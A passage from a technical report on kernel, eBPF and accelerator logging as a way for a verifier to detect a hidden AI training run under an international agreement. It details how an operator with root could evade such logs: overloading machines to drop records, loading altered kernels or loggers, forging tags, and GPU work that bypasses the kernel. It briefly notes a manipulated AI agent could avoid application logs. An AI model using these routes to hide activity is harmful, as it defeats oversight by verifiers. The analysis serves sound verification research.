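and a smaller reward for keeping the processor busy, since it could otherwise avoid all losses by slowing everything down.

The tests used eight benchmarks and two recorders, Sysdig and eAudit, with 80 kinds of system call under audit. Six benchmarks were light enough that neither recorder lost events under any scheduler. Results differed in the other two, a file search by many processes at once and a busy web server. In the file search, Sysdig lost 39% of events under Linux's default scheduler and more than 98% under two alternatives, while eAudit lost none under the default and about 15% under the alternatives. Venus had no observed losses in any test. Under Venus, the benchmarks ran 3.4% faster on average than under the default scheduler, but the two heavy tests with Sysdig took 49% longer, which Mao and colleagues attribute to the events lost under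 the default scheduler. Some exchanges of short messages between programs took about 20 times as long.

These figures come from two recorders that collect events through eBPF, a newer kernel mechanism, and not from auditd. But Linux Audit also puts events in a queue that a program empties, and Mao and colleagues include it among the systems that lose events. *eAudit*, the 2024 paper by Sekar, Kimm and Aich that introduced the second recorder, also reports that auditd, Sysdig and similar tools lose most events under sustained load.

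Venus is a useful improvement but falls short of what Anderson required. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they have only test results, not a formal guarantee of completeness. One of their experiments shows the danger of relying on such results: a version of the network with less information about the recorder lost no events on its training workloads, but lost 55% on a heavier workload it had not seen. They also have not tried Venus on high-performance computing clusters, the closest match to an AI data centre. For a verifier, halting the machine when the queue overflows is cruder but easier to reason about. If the operator may choose a setting that keeps the machine running, it can run a demanding workload when it wants records to go missing and blame the loss on the load.

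### A hostile user and a hostile root

Linux Audit is fairly tamper resistant against a user without root. The queue is in kernel memory, the log file belongs to root, and an ordinary user cannot change the rules. To alter a record, the user would first have to find a flaw that gives more privilege. An operator could therefore use Linux Audit to supervise its own employees or research agents, as long as the operator gives them no root access and guards against overload.

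Most of this protection disappears if the operator has root access. Root can stop the daemon, edit the log file and load different rules, and the lock prevents only the last of these. The operator also chooses the kernel and, because Linux is open source, can build one that makes no records for certain programs but still reports the agreed rules and a count of zero lost records. The operator decides when to reboot, so it can use one configuration while the verifier is looking and another during the hidden run. Even a tenant can usually do all this inside its rented machines. The lock would constrain such an operator only if the verifier learned of every reboot and could check which kernel and rules the machine had started with.

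### Storage that the kernel cannot rewrite

Most research on protecting audit logs concerns an intruder who starts as an ordinary user and then gains root. By then, the records of the break-in may still be in the queue or in a file, where the intruder can erase them. One defense is to move each record out of the kernel's reach almost immediately. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) does this with a small separate computer attached to the server by USB. The device adds new records to its own storage, and only a remote administrator with the right cryptographic key can have old ones changed or deleted.

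Sending every record separately would be too slow. On the test machines, the connections carried up to 78 times as much data per second in large blocks as in small ones, and a busy machine can create hundreds of thousands of records per second. Ahmad and colleagues therefore divided events into two classes. Before a critical event, such as a program start or a change of permissions, the kernel sends all waiting records to the device and lets the event go ahead only after the device confirms that it has them. For other events, such as opening a file, the program continues at once and the record follows within a fixed time. The longest possible delay is

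d = 2t + c,

where t is the time needed to send a full buffer and receive confirmation, and c is the time needed to free the processor and other resources for the job. The factor of two covers a record that arrives just after the previous batch has started to leave. In the prototype the limit was 15 milliseconds, and programs ran on average 6.3% slower than without auditing.

Gandhi and colleagues considered 15 milliseconds too long, because even a simple attack on their machine could tamper with the log in about 5. Their system, OmniLog, protects the record of every system call before the call goes ahead, without an external device. A monitor with more privilege than the operating system copies each record into memory that the kernel cannot change, and later writes it to a drive that the kernel cannot reach. If the kernel tries to switch off the machine, the monitor first saves whatever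 is still in memory. OmniLog slowed an Arm machine by 3.2% on average and an x86 machine by 3.6%. This is about an eighth or a ninth of auditd's overhead, mainly because OmniLog's records are much more compact and spend less time in transit.

Neither system can protect a record that the kernel never made. Both rely on the operating system to create records and assume that it works correctly until an attacker takes control. Gandhi and colleagues call that moment t_c and treat all later records as worthless. Ahmad and colleagues also ignore later records. Both systems protect the evidence from before t_c. Like forward authenticity, this doesn't help against an operator that was in control from the start.

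Both systems also assume that administrators can be trusted, but in this case the administrators work for the operator. If a verifier alone held the administrator's key, the operator could not order the device to delete anything. HardLog would then be a good store for whatever the kernel sent. But Ahmad and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model, and a site operator can unplug the device.

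### The kernel in the trusted computing base

The verifier could instead insist on a particular kernel and require attestation that the machine has loaded it. Many servers have a security chip that can provide this, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Ferro, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics Gathering for AI-based Trust Assessment*, propose using the same chip to protect records of system calls. The kernel calculates a hash of each record and passes it to the chip, which updates a stored value:

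new value = H(old value, hash of the record).

This is a hash chain like the ones for application logs, except that the chip stores the latest value, which software can add to but cannot set freely. The chip signs the value on request, so a verifier with the full list of records can detect later changes to them. The kernel still controls which records reach the chip, so the verifier has to trust the whole kernel.

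Even 20 million lines, a low figure for Linux, would be more than 60 times the size of GCOS III, and one line often becomes several instructions. Much of the source is for hardware that a given server doesn't have, and an operator can leave that part out. But even if that removed nine-tenths of the code, the remaining two million lines would still be far too many to trust. Almost any of the remaining code could interfere with the recorder, since it all runs with the same privilege.

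Gandhi and colleagues report that researchers discover hundreds of kernel vulnerabilities each year, so there is little reason to expect the remaining code to be sound. If the operator has to keep one approved kernel version, it can wait for someone to publish a flaw and then use that flaw to bypass the recorder. If the operator may install updates, the verifier has to keep examining new kernels.

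Moving record storage out of the kernel reduces the problem only slightly. On Arm, OmniLog's protected components needed about 700 lines of new or changed code, few enough to read in a day, but they run on top of larger existing software. The x86 prototype puts its monitor inside KVM, the hypervisor that comes with Linux, so the part meant to guard against the Linux kernel depends on a second Linux kernel. Gandhi and colleagues would have preferred a much smaller hypervisor, but found no mature one publicly available for x86. In both versions, the original kernel still creates the records.

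In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for methods that would work even against states determined to hide violations. One open research problem they list is how to use the software that manages a machine to check a workload's code and the location of its model and data. They assume "verifiable system software", a condition that a general-purpose Linux kernel does not meet.

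## Logging with eBPF programs in the kernel

Linux Audit is part of the kernel, so changing how it creates or protects records usually means building a new kernel. eBPF (Extended Berkeley Packet Filter) is a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel instead. Companies use it for security monitoring, performance measurement and network filtering. eAudit and Sysdig, the two recorders that Mao and colleagues tested, both use eBPF. An eBPF logger might suit a verifier because the operator could run a standard kernel and add one short program, which leaves less unfamiliar code to examine.

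### How an eBPF logger works

On one of the 64 servers in the example, an eBPF logger would work like this:

1. The administrator compiles the logger into bytecode, a simple intermediate code, and asks the kernel to load it.
2. A checker in the kernel analyses the bytecode and refuses any program that might crash the kernel, access memory improperly or run forever.
3. The kernel translates the program into the processor's own instructions and attaches it to a chosen point, such as the start of the `execve` system call.
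4. When the scheduler's software starts the training program with that call, the eBPF program runs. It can read the details of the call and can even block it.
5. The eBPF program writes a record to a buffer in kernel memory. An ordinary program collects the record from there and saves it to disk.

Kernel developers call the checker "the verifier", but it is unrelated to the outside party that relies on the log. It establishes only that a program is safe to run, so its approval is no evidence that a log is complete or accurate. It would approve a logger that omits every launch from one account, records nothing, or writes false program names. It also cannot determine whether the chosen attachment points cover every way of starting a run.

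The checker's rules also limit what a logger can do. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) list the restrictions that matter most for cryptography: eBPF programs have very little memory and cannot use variable-length loops or the processor's encryption instructions. Their logger, Nitro, works within these limits, and they believe it is the first tamper-evident logger to run entirely in eBPF.

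### Nitro's design and its losses under load

Records waiting in a queue are exposed to an intruder who gains root. Nitro therefore signs each record inside the kernel during the system call, before the record enters the queue. The signature is a message authentication code, or tag, a short string calculated from the record and a secret key. Checking a tag requires the same secret key that made it, whereas anyone can check the digital signatures on application logs with a public key.

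Nitro logs 68 system calls, including those for starting programs, changing users, opening files, making network connections, and the individual reads and writes that administrators usually leave out of Linux Audit. It does not log `ioctl`, the usual call for sending commands to a device such as an accelerator. Nitro can record this much partly because its records are small. In a simulation of a mail server, they averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for auditd.

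Older tamper-evident loggers kept a single sequence of keys, so the processor's cores had to take turns signing. Nitro gives each core its own key and tag. On a machine with 36 cores, it keeps about 1.2 KB of secrets in memory, compared with the 3.2 MB that an earlier system, KennyLoggings, calculated in advance.

Nitro also moves records less often. Every 200 milliseconds, each core passes the contents of its 32 KB buffer to a shared buffer, which a collecting program empties once a second. If no core fills its own buffer more than once between transfers, the shared buffer needs to hold at least

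(1 s ÷ 0.2 s) × 36 × 32 KB = 5,760 KB.

Zhao and colleagues made the buffer 64 MB, more than 11 times the calculated size. But a core under enough load can fill its own buffer early, and the collecting program can fall behind, so the calculation does not guarantee that every record is kept.

Zhao and colleagues measured the losses on virtual machines with 36 logical cores, using seven demanding benchmarks and repeating each test 30 times. For comparison, they used QuickLog2, a tamper-evident logger built on Linux Audit, and eAudit, which has no cryptographic protection. They also added Nitro's signing method to eAudit without redesigning the rest of it.

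| Recorder | Tamper-evident | Lowest loss | Highest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% | 98% |
| eAudit with signing added | Yes | 9.8% | 52% |
| eAudit | No | 0% | 4.9% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% | 2.2% |

All four recorders did best when the machine was compiling the Linux kernel and worst when it was running a program that repeatedly read and wrote data. The result for eAudit with signing shows how much overhead the cryptography can create when a designer simply adds it to an existing recorder.

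A loss of 2.2% in a stress test is good for investigating break-ins, but it falls short of complete mediation. Random losses of that size would almost certainly leave some of the 64 program starts in the log. However, as with Linux Audit, the operator could overload its own machines when it wanted to hide something. NoDrop, an earlier system that relies on a feature of Intel processors, guarantees that it loses nothing. Its overhead was on average more than ten times Nitro's, but a verifier might accept that overhead in return for the guarantee, particularly if the logger had to record only a few kinds of event.

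Nitro-R, a variant of Nitro, discards repeated events before signing them. It removed 88% of the records in the stress tests. Zhao and colleagues recommend ordinary Nitro for users who need more complete logs, such as financial platforms and government facilities.

### Forward authenticity in three log entries

Nitro's signing method changes the key after each log entry and destroys the old one. This gives it forward authenticity, which means that an attacker who takes over the machine cannot alter earlier entries without being detected, even with every secret still in memory.

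At the beginning, the auditor picks a random key K₁ and a random state S₁, stores them on the server and keeps a copy. The state is a second secret, used to produce later keys. Starting from T₀ = 0, the logger updates the tag for each entry eᵢ:

Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ⊕ G(Kᵢ, eᵢ).

G calculates a tag for one entry, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit so that combining with the same string twice cancels out. The logger then calculates the next state and key,

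Sᵢ₊₁ = F(Sᵢ, 0) and Kᵢ₊₁ = F(Sᵢ, 1),

and overwrites the old ones. Anyone who has Sᵢ can calculate all later keys, but F works in only one direction, so nobody can feasibly recover the earlier ones.

Suppose an intruder gets into a server through an ordinary account, and one core records three entries:

1. The account starts an unfamiliar program.
2. The program makes a system call that exploits a flaw in the kernel and gives the intruder root.
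3. The intruder opens the log file.

The logger signs the second entry before the intruder can use root. At that point the memory holds K₃, S₃ and the tag

T₂ = G(K₁, e₁) ⊕ G(K₂, e₂).

To replace e₂ with a harmless entry e₂′, the intruder needs the tag

T₂ ⊕ G(K₂, e₂) ⊕ G(K₂, e₂′),

which nobody can calculate without K₂, and the logger has already overwritten K₂. Nitro's tags are 64 bits long, so the chance of guessing the right one is about 1 in 2⁶⁴. The third entry has no such protection. K₃ is still in memory, so the intruder can stop the logger from recording the opening of the log file and sign a false entry in its place.

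The intruder could also try to delete e₂ and present a log with only one entry, but this requires T₁. KennyLoggings saved every tag unencrypted beside its entry, so an intruder could copy T₁ from the disk. Nitro saves tags only occasionally and encrypts them, in this case as T₁ ⊕ F(S₁, 2). Decrypting this requires S₁, which the logger has also overwritten. If somebody has altered the log, the auditor can also use the saved tags to find the last one that still matches and trust the entries up to that point.

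Zhao and colleagues prove that anyone who can beat this method can also break the standard cryptographic function it uses. They also ran two attack scenarios 20 times each, and Nitro detected the tampering every time. One scenario came from an attack on a flaw in the eBPF checker that was published in 2017. The checker is part of the trusted computing base too, because an attacker who gets an unsafe program past it can take control of the kernel.

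Nitro provides only tamper evidence, so an intruder with root can still wipe the log from the disk, and the auditor will know only that it is missing. If a buffer fills under overload and discards a record that Nitro has already signed, the auditor's calculation will not match the final tag, just as if somebody had deleted the record.

### An operator with root from the start

The proof depends on the attacker starting without root and gaining it only after the logger has signed the entries that record the break-in. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot read secrets in kernel memory before gaining root.

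This premise does not hold for an operator that has root from the start. That operator can read K₁ and S₁ as soon as they are on the server and calculate every key the logger will ever use. It can then rewrite any entry and recalculate the tags, like an operator that holds the signing key to an application log.

The verifier already has a copy of K₁ to check the log, but the logger also needs a key whenever it signs an entry. Keeping the only copy of the secret where the operator cannot reach it would therefore mean moving the signing there too.

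A separate device under the verifier's control could tag each record the server sends it, so the operator could no longer forge the tags on old entries. But like HardLog, the device would depend on the operator's kernel to make the records, and the designer would have to choose between delaying system calls and leaving a short period in which root could change a record.

Alternatively, the verifier could deliver K₁ to the server in a form that only the approved logger can read. Forward authenticity would then protect all entries logged before the operator first read the kernel's memory. But an operator with root might do that within seconds of starting the machine, and the verifier would not know when. To prevent this, the hardware would have to keep the key out of root's reach and give it only to a machine running the right software.

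Collecting the tags often would help more modestly. If the verifier received the latest tags every minute, the operator could rewrite only about the last minute of the log without being detected. But, like publishing the hashes of an application log, this does nothing about a run the operator leaves out from the beginning.

### The claim that eBPF logs are tamper-resistant

Companies that sell eBPF monitoring sometimes make a stronger claim. *Runtime Observability for AI Agents* (Hirschberg, 2026) ranks sources of evidence about AI agents in four tiers. Hirschberg co-founded ARMO, a security company whose product includes an eBPF sensor. The top tier, "Tamper-resistant", contains eBPF and cloud providers' audit logs. Records that an application makes through OpenTelemetry are in the third tier, and an agent's reports about itself are in the last.

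The argument for the ranking is sound when the workload is the adversary. An AI agent that has gone wrong or been manipulated through its prompts can avoid the application's log, but it still needs the kernel to start a program or open a network connection. Without root, it cannot remove the eBPF program that records these actions. As with Linux Audit, an honest operator could therefore use the log to supervise its research agents. Because the log can show that a connection opened but not which prompt led to it, Hirschberg recommends combining the log with application records.

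However, the host's administrator, unlike the agent, can unload the eBPF program, replace it with one that skips certain events, or start the machine without it. Hirschberg puts the records of a service mesh, software that manages traffic between programs in a cluster, in the second tier because an attacker who controls the cluster's management system could change the mesh's settings. The same reasoning applies to the eBPF sensor, because he recommends installing it through that system as a DaemonSet, an instruction to run one copy on every server. Whoever controls the system can delete the instruction or exclude 64 servers from it.

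He also suggests testing each source by asking whether the workload could disable it without the operator's team noticing. For an AI agreement, the test is whether the operator could disable it without the verifier noticing. An eBPF logger alone fails this test even against a tenant, who has root inside the rented machines. A cloud provider's audit log might pass against a tenant because the provider creates it, but it records requests to the provider's services, not everything that happens inside a machine.

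### Signed eBPF programs

Signing the logger would make it harder to load a different one. In Linux's accepted method, the kernel checks the signature on a small loader program, which then checks the data from which it sets up the real program. Some developers wanted the kernel to check both the loader and the data. In May 2026, Boscaccy (2026), in *[PATCH v7 00/10] Reintroduce Hornet LSM* submitted the seventh version of Hornet, a kernel module that would do so. He presented it as a solution for users who need strict audit trails.

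According to the Linux kernel documentation for Hornet, the module would check a signature on an eBPF program's instructions when someone loads the program. The signature could also cover the hashes of the program's maps, the tables in which eBPF programs keep data. Hornet would then classify the program and pass the classification to other security modules, which would decide whether to allow the program. The cover letter of the previous version, *[v6 00/10] Reintroduce Hornet LSM*, describes an important advantage of this design: those modules would know the result of the signature check before deciding.

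Hornet is unlikely to become part of standard Linux. On 2 June 2026, Linus Torvalds, who has the final say on what goes into the kernel, asked for it to be removed from the collection of changes being tested for future versions and wrote that he would never accept it. The developers responsible for eBPF had rejected it, and it had started to conflict with other changes. Moore (2026), who maintains the kernel's security modules, replied in *-next status as at v7.1-rc6* that the conflict had been easy to fix and asked why the eBPF developers' objection should be enough to block a change outside their own code. Torvalds (2026) answered in the same discussion that he was not competent to choose between the two ways of checking signatures and had to rely on the maintainers. A verifier that wanted Hornet would therefore need a modified kernel, which somebody would have to maintain.

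Neither method would give much protection against a hostile operator. A signature can show that a logger is the approved version, but it can't force the operator to load that logger. The operator also chooses the kernel and can use one that skips the check or trusts additional keys. Even on a kernel that enforces the check properly, the protection is limited to loading and a few later checks. Hornet's threat model, as given in a copy of the code on syzbot, an automated testing service for Linux, excludes attacks after a program has been loaded and verified.

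Fuhriman (2026), in *MITRE's New Framework*, considers the main weakness of signing to be that an attacker with root can change an eBPF program in memory after the kernel has approved it. The logs may still look normal. In some systems that his company, Invary, had tested by attack, malicious activity went unnoticed because someone had silently disabled the program that logged system calls. Invary sells software to detect such changes, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but his account fits with what root can do in general.

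### MITRE's draft framework for checks at run time

Invary also helped write a proposed standard for repeated checks of a running machine. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, released the draft on 16 July 2026. The page for MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* gave 31 August as the deadline for comments. The working group plans to publish a final specification after considering the comments.

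*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a draft by Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), notes that most attestation covers only the moment when a machine starts. Software that passes the check can be altered an hour later. The framework therefore divides the evidence into three layers, covering the hardware and firmware, the loaded software, and the machine's behaviour while running. It recommends repeating the behaviour checks every 60 seconds.

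For the kernel, the draft lists four kinds of evidence:

- a hash of the table that directs system calls to the right kernel code;
- a hash of a similar table for interrupts, the signals that make the processor stop and deal with an event;
- a list of the loaded kernel modules;
- a deeper examination of the structures in kernel memory, which needs specialised software.

Fuhriman presents the framework as a solution to tampering with eBPF programs, but none of the four items mentions those programs. Spina and colleagues also acknowledge that checking fixed structures misses some ways of redirecting kernel functions, including through the kinds of attachment point that eBPF programs use. They say that a thorough implementation should list the active attachments and compare them with the expected ones, and that an implementation that does not must disclose the gap. The framework itself uses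 eBPF sensors to collect evidence about program starts and network connections, so that evidence is unreliable if nobody checks the sensors.

Two features would suit a verifier. First, platform vendors set the approved values for the kernel and the monitoring software, and a tenant cannot override them. If the verifier had a say in those values, the tenant could not approve its own altered logger. Second, the comparison takes place inside or next to the protected machine, and only a signed result leaves it. This keeps the operator's secrets private, but the verifier has to trust the software that makes the comparison.

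The framework gives the bound party more control at run time. The organisation that operates the application sets the list of permitted behaviour, the parameters of the kernel checks and how often the checks run. Even at the recommended interval of 60 seconds, a change made and reversed between two checks could go unnoticed. The hidden run lasts 48 hours, long enough for 2,880 checks on each server at that interval, but its programs may all start in the first few seconds, leaving little more for a logger of program starts to record.

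The run is also unlikely to look suspicious. Spina and colleagues warn that their behavioural checks cannot detect an adversary who stays within the expected profile, and another training run is normal on a cluster built for training. The sensors could record the run's processes and connections, but evidence about activity on the accelerators, such as how a program uses their memory, depends on what each manufacturer's tools can report. The draft notes that this is not yet standardised.

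## Accelerator work that the operating system does not see

Linux Audit and Nitro both record system calls, but most of a training run happens without any. A program needs the kernel to get access to the accelerators, but after that it normally sends them work by writing directly to memory that it shares with them. Chip makers chose this design for speed, because an accelerator could spend much of its time waiting if the program had to make a system call for every small piece of work.

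### One training step

Training repeats the same step many times. In the example of the hidden run, each accelerator takes a batch of training data, calculates the model's errors, and works out how to adjust the model to reduce them. The 512 accelerators then combine their results and update the model. The kernel takes part in this as follows:

| When | Action | System call? |
| --- | --- | --- |
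| Once | Start the program and open the accelerators | Yes |
| Once | Allocate and map memory | Yes |
| Once | Create queues for the accelerators and network cards | Yes |
| Every step | Read the next batch of data from storage | Usually |
| Every step | Put commands in a queue and signal the accelerator | Normally no |
| Every step | Calculate | No |
| Every step | Exchange results with other accelerators | Normally no |
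| Occasionally | Save a copy of the model | Usually |

If each step took 10 seconds, the run would have 17,280 steps. The program may need more memory or another queue during the run, but training software generally reuses what it already has.

### Queues and doorbells

Programs normally use NVIDIA's GPUs through CUDA, the company's programming platform. The driver consists of a kernel component, whose source code NVIDIA published in 2022, and a closed-source library that runs in user space, meaning inside the program and without the kernel's privileges. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) explains that the library handles most requests itself and makes system calls only for operations that need kernel privileges, such as mapping memory.

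During set-up, the kernel gives the program access to a queue and to the doorbell, a register on the GPU that signals new work. The library can then submit work without the kernel:

1. It writes commands into a buffer in memory.
2. It adds an entry to the queue with the buffer's address and length.
3. It advances a counter that marks the end of the queue.
4. It writes the queue's identifier to the doorbell.
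5. The GPU reads the new entry, fetches the commands and carries them out.

When the GPU finishes, it writes an agreed value to memory, where the program can read it, again without a system call.

One ring of the doorbell can start a lot of work. A CUDA graph is a sequence of operations that a program prepares once and can launch repeatedly, which suits training because its steps are so similar. Yan and colleagues tested graphs of up to 2,000 GPU functions on an A40 GPU. (CUDA programmers call these functions kernels, but they are unrelated to the operating system's kernel.) With CUDA 11.8, longer graphs needed more rings, and the longest took 209 microseconds to launch. With CUDA 13.0, one ring was enough for any length, and the longest graph took 5.9 microseconds to launch.

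The launch commands for those 2,000 functions totaled only 2,216 bytes, or about one byte per function, presumably because the program had uploaded most of the details beforehand. A logger that recorded every ring and the commands behind it would also need a record of the upload to show what the GPU did.

AMD has a similar design, described in *User Mode Queues*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation. The program asks the kernel to create a queue, and the kernel checks the request. From then on, the program deals directly with the GPU's firmware. The design reduces overhead and lets the GPU submit work to itself without involving the kernel or any program on the main processor.

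### Transfers between accelerators

Accelerators in the same server usually exchange data over fast direct links. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, lets code on one GPU use another GPU's memory with ordinary read and write instructions (Hamidouche, Bachan and colleagues, *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL*, 2025). The operating system kernel does not handle these instructions. The links on an H100 GPU can carry 900 GB per second in both directions combined, according to *NCCL EP* (2026).

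Large clusters move data between servers using remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another server's memory without involving that server's main processor. The kernel creates the card's queues and tracks which program owns them. But *Userspace verbs access*, another page of the Linux kernel documentation, explains that programs typically start transfers by writing to the card's registers, without a system call.

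The card can also read directly from GPU memory, so the data doesn't have to pass through the server's main memory. Before the first transfer, the kernel has to pin the GPU memory, which means holding it at a fixed address where the card can reach it. Pinning can take milliseconds, so NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) recommends leaving the memory pinned for later transfers, which can then proceed without entering the kernel. A system-call log might therefore have one entry for a region of memory that the program uses in thousands of transfers.

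In NCCL's older design, the GPU puts a description of each transfer in a queue, and a thread on the main processor passes it to the network card. Newer software lets the GPU pass the request to the card itself. This is particularly useful for mixture-of-experts models, in which the GPU decides during the calculation which part of the model handles each piece of text, and that part may be on another server. *GPU-Initiated Communication* (Baydamirli, Ismayilov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the GPU writes the request in its own memory, then notifies the card by writing to its doorbell register. The paper's minimal version took 0.7 microseconds to issue a small transfer and 4.0 to complete it.

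With many queues in use, the rate reached 260 million messages per second. Even if a logger could intercept these messages, it would have to handle hundreds of times the event rate of the busy machines HardLog was designed for.

The kernel can stop the GPU from ringing the card's doorbell. Giving one device access to another's registers is a potential security hazard, and NVIDIA's kernel driver allows it only if the administrator sets a particular option. Without that option, the GPU still writes the request, but a thread on the main processor forwards the signal. Baydamirli and colleagues found that this arrangement reached almost the same peak rate, 257 to 258 million messages per second. *Obaleth* (2026) uses it on up to 128 GPUs. A verifier could ask operators to leave the option off with little loss of speed, but this wouldn't improve the log much, because the forwarding thread belongs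 to the program and also writes directly to the card.

Storage access may also come to bypass the kernel. Reading a file normally requires system calls, but *uGDS* (2026) describes software that detaches a drive from the kernel's storage driver and lets a library in the program control it directly, which speeds up transfers from the drive to the GPU. If a server kept its training data on such a drive, the log would probably contain no entries for the individual reads.

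### What the log shows about the hidden run

Suppose the kernel is honest, the rules cover program starts and exits and the opening of files and devices, and no records are lost. A system-call log of the 48-hour run would then answer some of the verifier's questions:

| Question | Answer in the log |
| --- | --- |
| Which program ran, where and when? | Yes, on all 64 servers |
| Who started it? | The account, but not whether an agent was using it |
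| How many accelerators did it open, and for how long? | Eight per server for 48 hours |
| Which data did it open, and when did it save files? | Usually |
| How busy were the accelerators? | No |
| Was it training a model or using a finished one? | Not directly |
| How large was the model, and what was the experiment? | No, unless a file name or command gives it away |
| What did the accelerators send each other? | No |

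The log therefore supports the claim that the program held 512 accelerators for 24,576 accelerator-hours, but not that it used them for that long. A researcher who leaves a session open over the weekend can hold a GPU without doing any work on it, and the log would look much the same. Researchers also sometimes run several experiments in one long-lived process, and the log then has a single program start for all of them.

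File records give some indirect evidence. If the program saved a large new file every hour, it was probably training, since a program that only runs a finished model has little reason to do this. An operator that described the run as inference would have to explain those files. However, this evidence depends on how the program stores its results, and it doesn't identify the experiment.

Recording more system calls would add detail about how a program sets up an accelerator, but not about the work the accelerator does. Programs send most set-up requests through `ioctl`, the device call that Nitro leaves out. gVisor's *GPU Support* shows that software can intercept these requests. gVisor is a sandbox, a layer that separates a program from the kernel, and it forwards the program's `ioctl` calls to NVIDIA's driver. It supports a wide range of AI software, including language models. A logger at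 the same point could record every request for memory or a queue, but not the commands that the program later wrote to the queue, because they would not pass through that point.

### Anderson's rule and the unchecked components

This arrangement is reasonable for controlling access. The kernel decides which memory and queues a program may use, and the hardware enforces the decision, much as the HIS 635 compared every address with limits that its supervisor had set. The hardware blocks a program that tries to go beyond its own area, even though the kernel isn't involved at that moment. But hardware doesn't normally record the operations it permits, so a log kept at the same place can be incomplete even when every access is checked.

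Under Anderson's rule about suspended checks, anything that acts without the logger becomes part of the security apparatus. For a log of what the accelerators computed, this includes at least:

- the program and its user-space driver library, which write the commands;
- the accelerator's firmware, which helps manage the queues and can accept work that the accelerator submits to itself;
- the network card and its firmware, which move data in and out of accelerator memory.

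A logger in the driver library could miss some work. CUDA programs normally submit their work through the library, but it is in the program's own memory, and the program can also write to the queue without it. Yan and colleagues did this to measure the hardware without CUDA's overhead. The library is also closed source, so a verifier could not easily check what it does.

The size of the trusted computing base depends on what the verifier wants to know. To learn only which program held which accelerators, the verifier has to trust the kernel, its part of the driver and the layers below. The verifier also has to trust all the components above to learn what the accelerators computed.

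### Recording at the doorbell

Yan and colleagues put the kernel back in the path by modifying the kernel part of NVIDIA's driver. The program still needs the kernel to map the doorbell, and the modified driver sets a watchpoint at that moment. A watchpoint is a debugging feature of the main processor that interrupts a program when it writes to a chosen address. Each time the program rings the doorbell, the driver pauses it, follows the queue to the new commands, copies them, and then passes the signal on to the GPU. Checking the registers at regular intervals would be simpler but could miss submissions.

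The method captures complete submissions, but it was designed for studying performance. Yan and colleagues used the unmodified driver for all their speed measurements, so the overhead of running the method for 48 hours on a busy server is unclear. Many of the commands that launch CUDA graphs have no public explanation, so for graphs they counted doorbell rings and bytes and did not try to interpret every command. Because the watchpoint is in the main processor, it presumably wouldn't catch a doorbell that the GPU itself rings.

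AMD's graphics driver has an option that allows only kernel-managed queues, which makes each submission a system call. The kernel documentation presents the option mainly as a way to test kernel-managed and user-space queues. The documentation also compares the new user-space queues with those of KFD, AMD's existing compute driver, so the option may not affect the queues that AI programs already use. In any case, an operator with root access decides whether to enable the option, just as it decides whether to install a modified NVIDIA driver.

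### eBPF on accelerators

Several projects since 2025 have tried to extend eBPF to GPUs. The simplest approach, described in *Auto-Instrumentation for GPU Performance using eBPF* (Grcevski, 2025), runs on the main processor and attaches probes to CUDA calls, including those that launch GPU functions and allocate memory. These probes record much more than a system-call log, but only when a program uses the calls they cover. Engineers can also turn them on or off during a training job, which helps them find performance problems but also lets an operator choose which parts of the run to log.

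Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *gpu_ext* that eBPF on the host can trace commands to the driver but not what happens inside the GPU. Their system therefore has hooks in two places. One set is in the kernel part of NVIDIA's driver, where eBPF programs can run when an application creates or closes a queue, or when the driver moves data between main memory and the GPU. The eBPF programs can also refuse to create a queue, so these hooks could control access to the accelerator. With the hooks enabled but no eBPF program attached, the overhead was below 0.2%.

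The other hooks are in the GPU's own code. Before a GPU function runs, gpu_ext intercepts the program's CUDA calls and inserts eBPF code into the function, for example at its start or where it uses memory. The inserted code then runs on the GPU along with the original calculation. Zheng and colleagues compared three monitoring tools built this way with versions built on NVBit, an existing tool for modifying GPU programs:

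| Tool | What it measures | Overhead with gpu_ext | Overhead with NVBit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| kernelretsnoop | When blocks of threads finish | 8% | 85% |
| threadhist | How evenly work is divided among threads | 3% | 87% |
| launchlate | Delay in launching GPU functions | 14% | 93% |

The overhead is the slowdown measured while a small language model processed its input on one P40, an old GPU. It might be quite different for a training run on 512 modern accelerators. A more detailed log would probably also add more overhead than these tools, each of which collects only one kind of information.

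Much of the improvement comes from running the eBPF code once for each group of 32 threads that execute together. *eGPU* (2025), an earlier workshop paper from some of the same researchers, introduced inserting eBPF code into running GPU functions, but it ran the code separately for every thread. Running it once per group reduced the overhead by 60–80% in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Both systems build on bpftime, software for running eBPF outside the kernel. Zheng, Yu and Yang say in *Write and Run eBPF on GPU with bpftime* that it works with NVIDIA and AMD GPUs but that GPU support is still experimental.

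The design also gives up some accuracy for speed. GPU access to a table in the server's main memory is about 6,000 times slower than operations on the GPU, so gpu_ext keeps frequently used data on the GPU and copies it to main memory from time to time. The copy can be slightly out of date. Approximate statistics are enough for deciding which data to keep in GPU memory, but a verifier would need to know that the log contained every relevant event. The published tests measure performance and don't establish that the log is complete.

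As with eBPF on the host, the operator's administrator controls the hooks. Zheng and colleagues assume administrators are trustworthy but the eBPF programs might contain mistakes. Their trusted computing base includes the kernel, the gpu_ext module, the compiler that produces the GPU code, and the GPU's driver and firmware. A verifier would get more information about the run but would have more software to check.

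Even these hooks miss work on the network card. *The Fabric Is the Cluster Driver* (2026) proposes adding eBPF hooks there, which would run when the card receives a transfer request and when it completes one. They would cover many of the transfers missing from a system-call log, including those the GPU starts itself. But some of the recording would happen on the card, so the verifier would still have to trust the card's firmware and whoever loads the eBPF programs.

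## Logging in the hypervisor

A logger can also run in the hypervisor, which sits beneath the guest (a virtual machine and the operating system inside it). The guest's root account has full control over the guest's kernel but none over the hypervisor, so the logger keeps working even when an attacker controls the whole guest. However, it can record less detail about the workload than a logger inside the guest.

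### What the hypervisor controls

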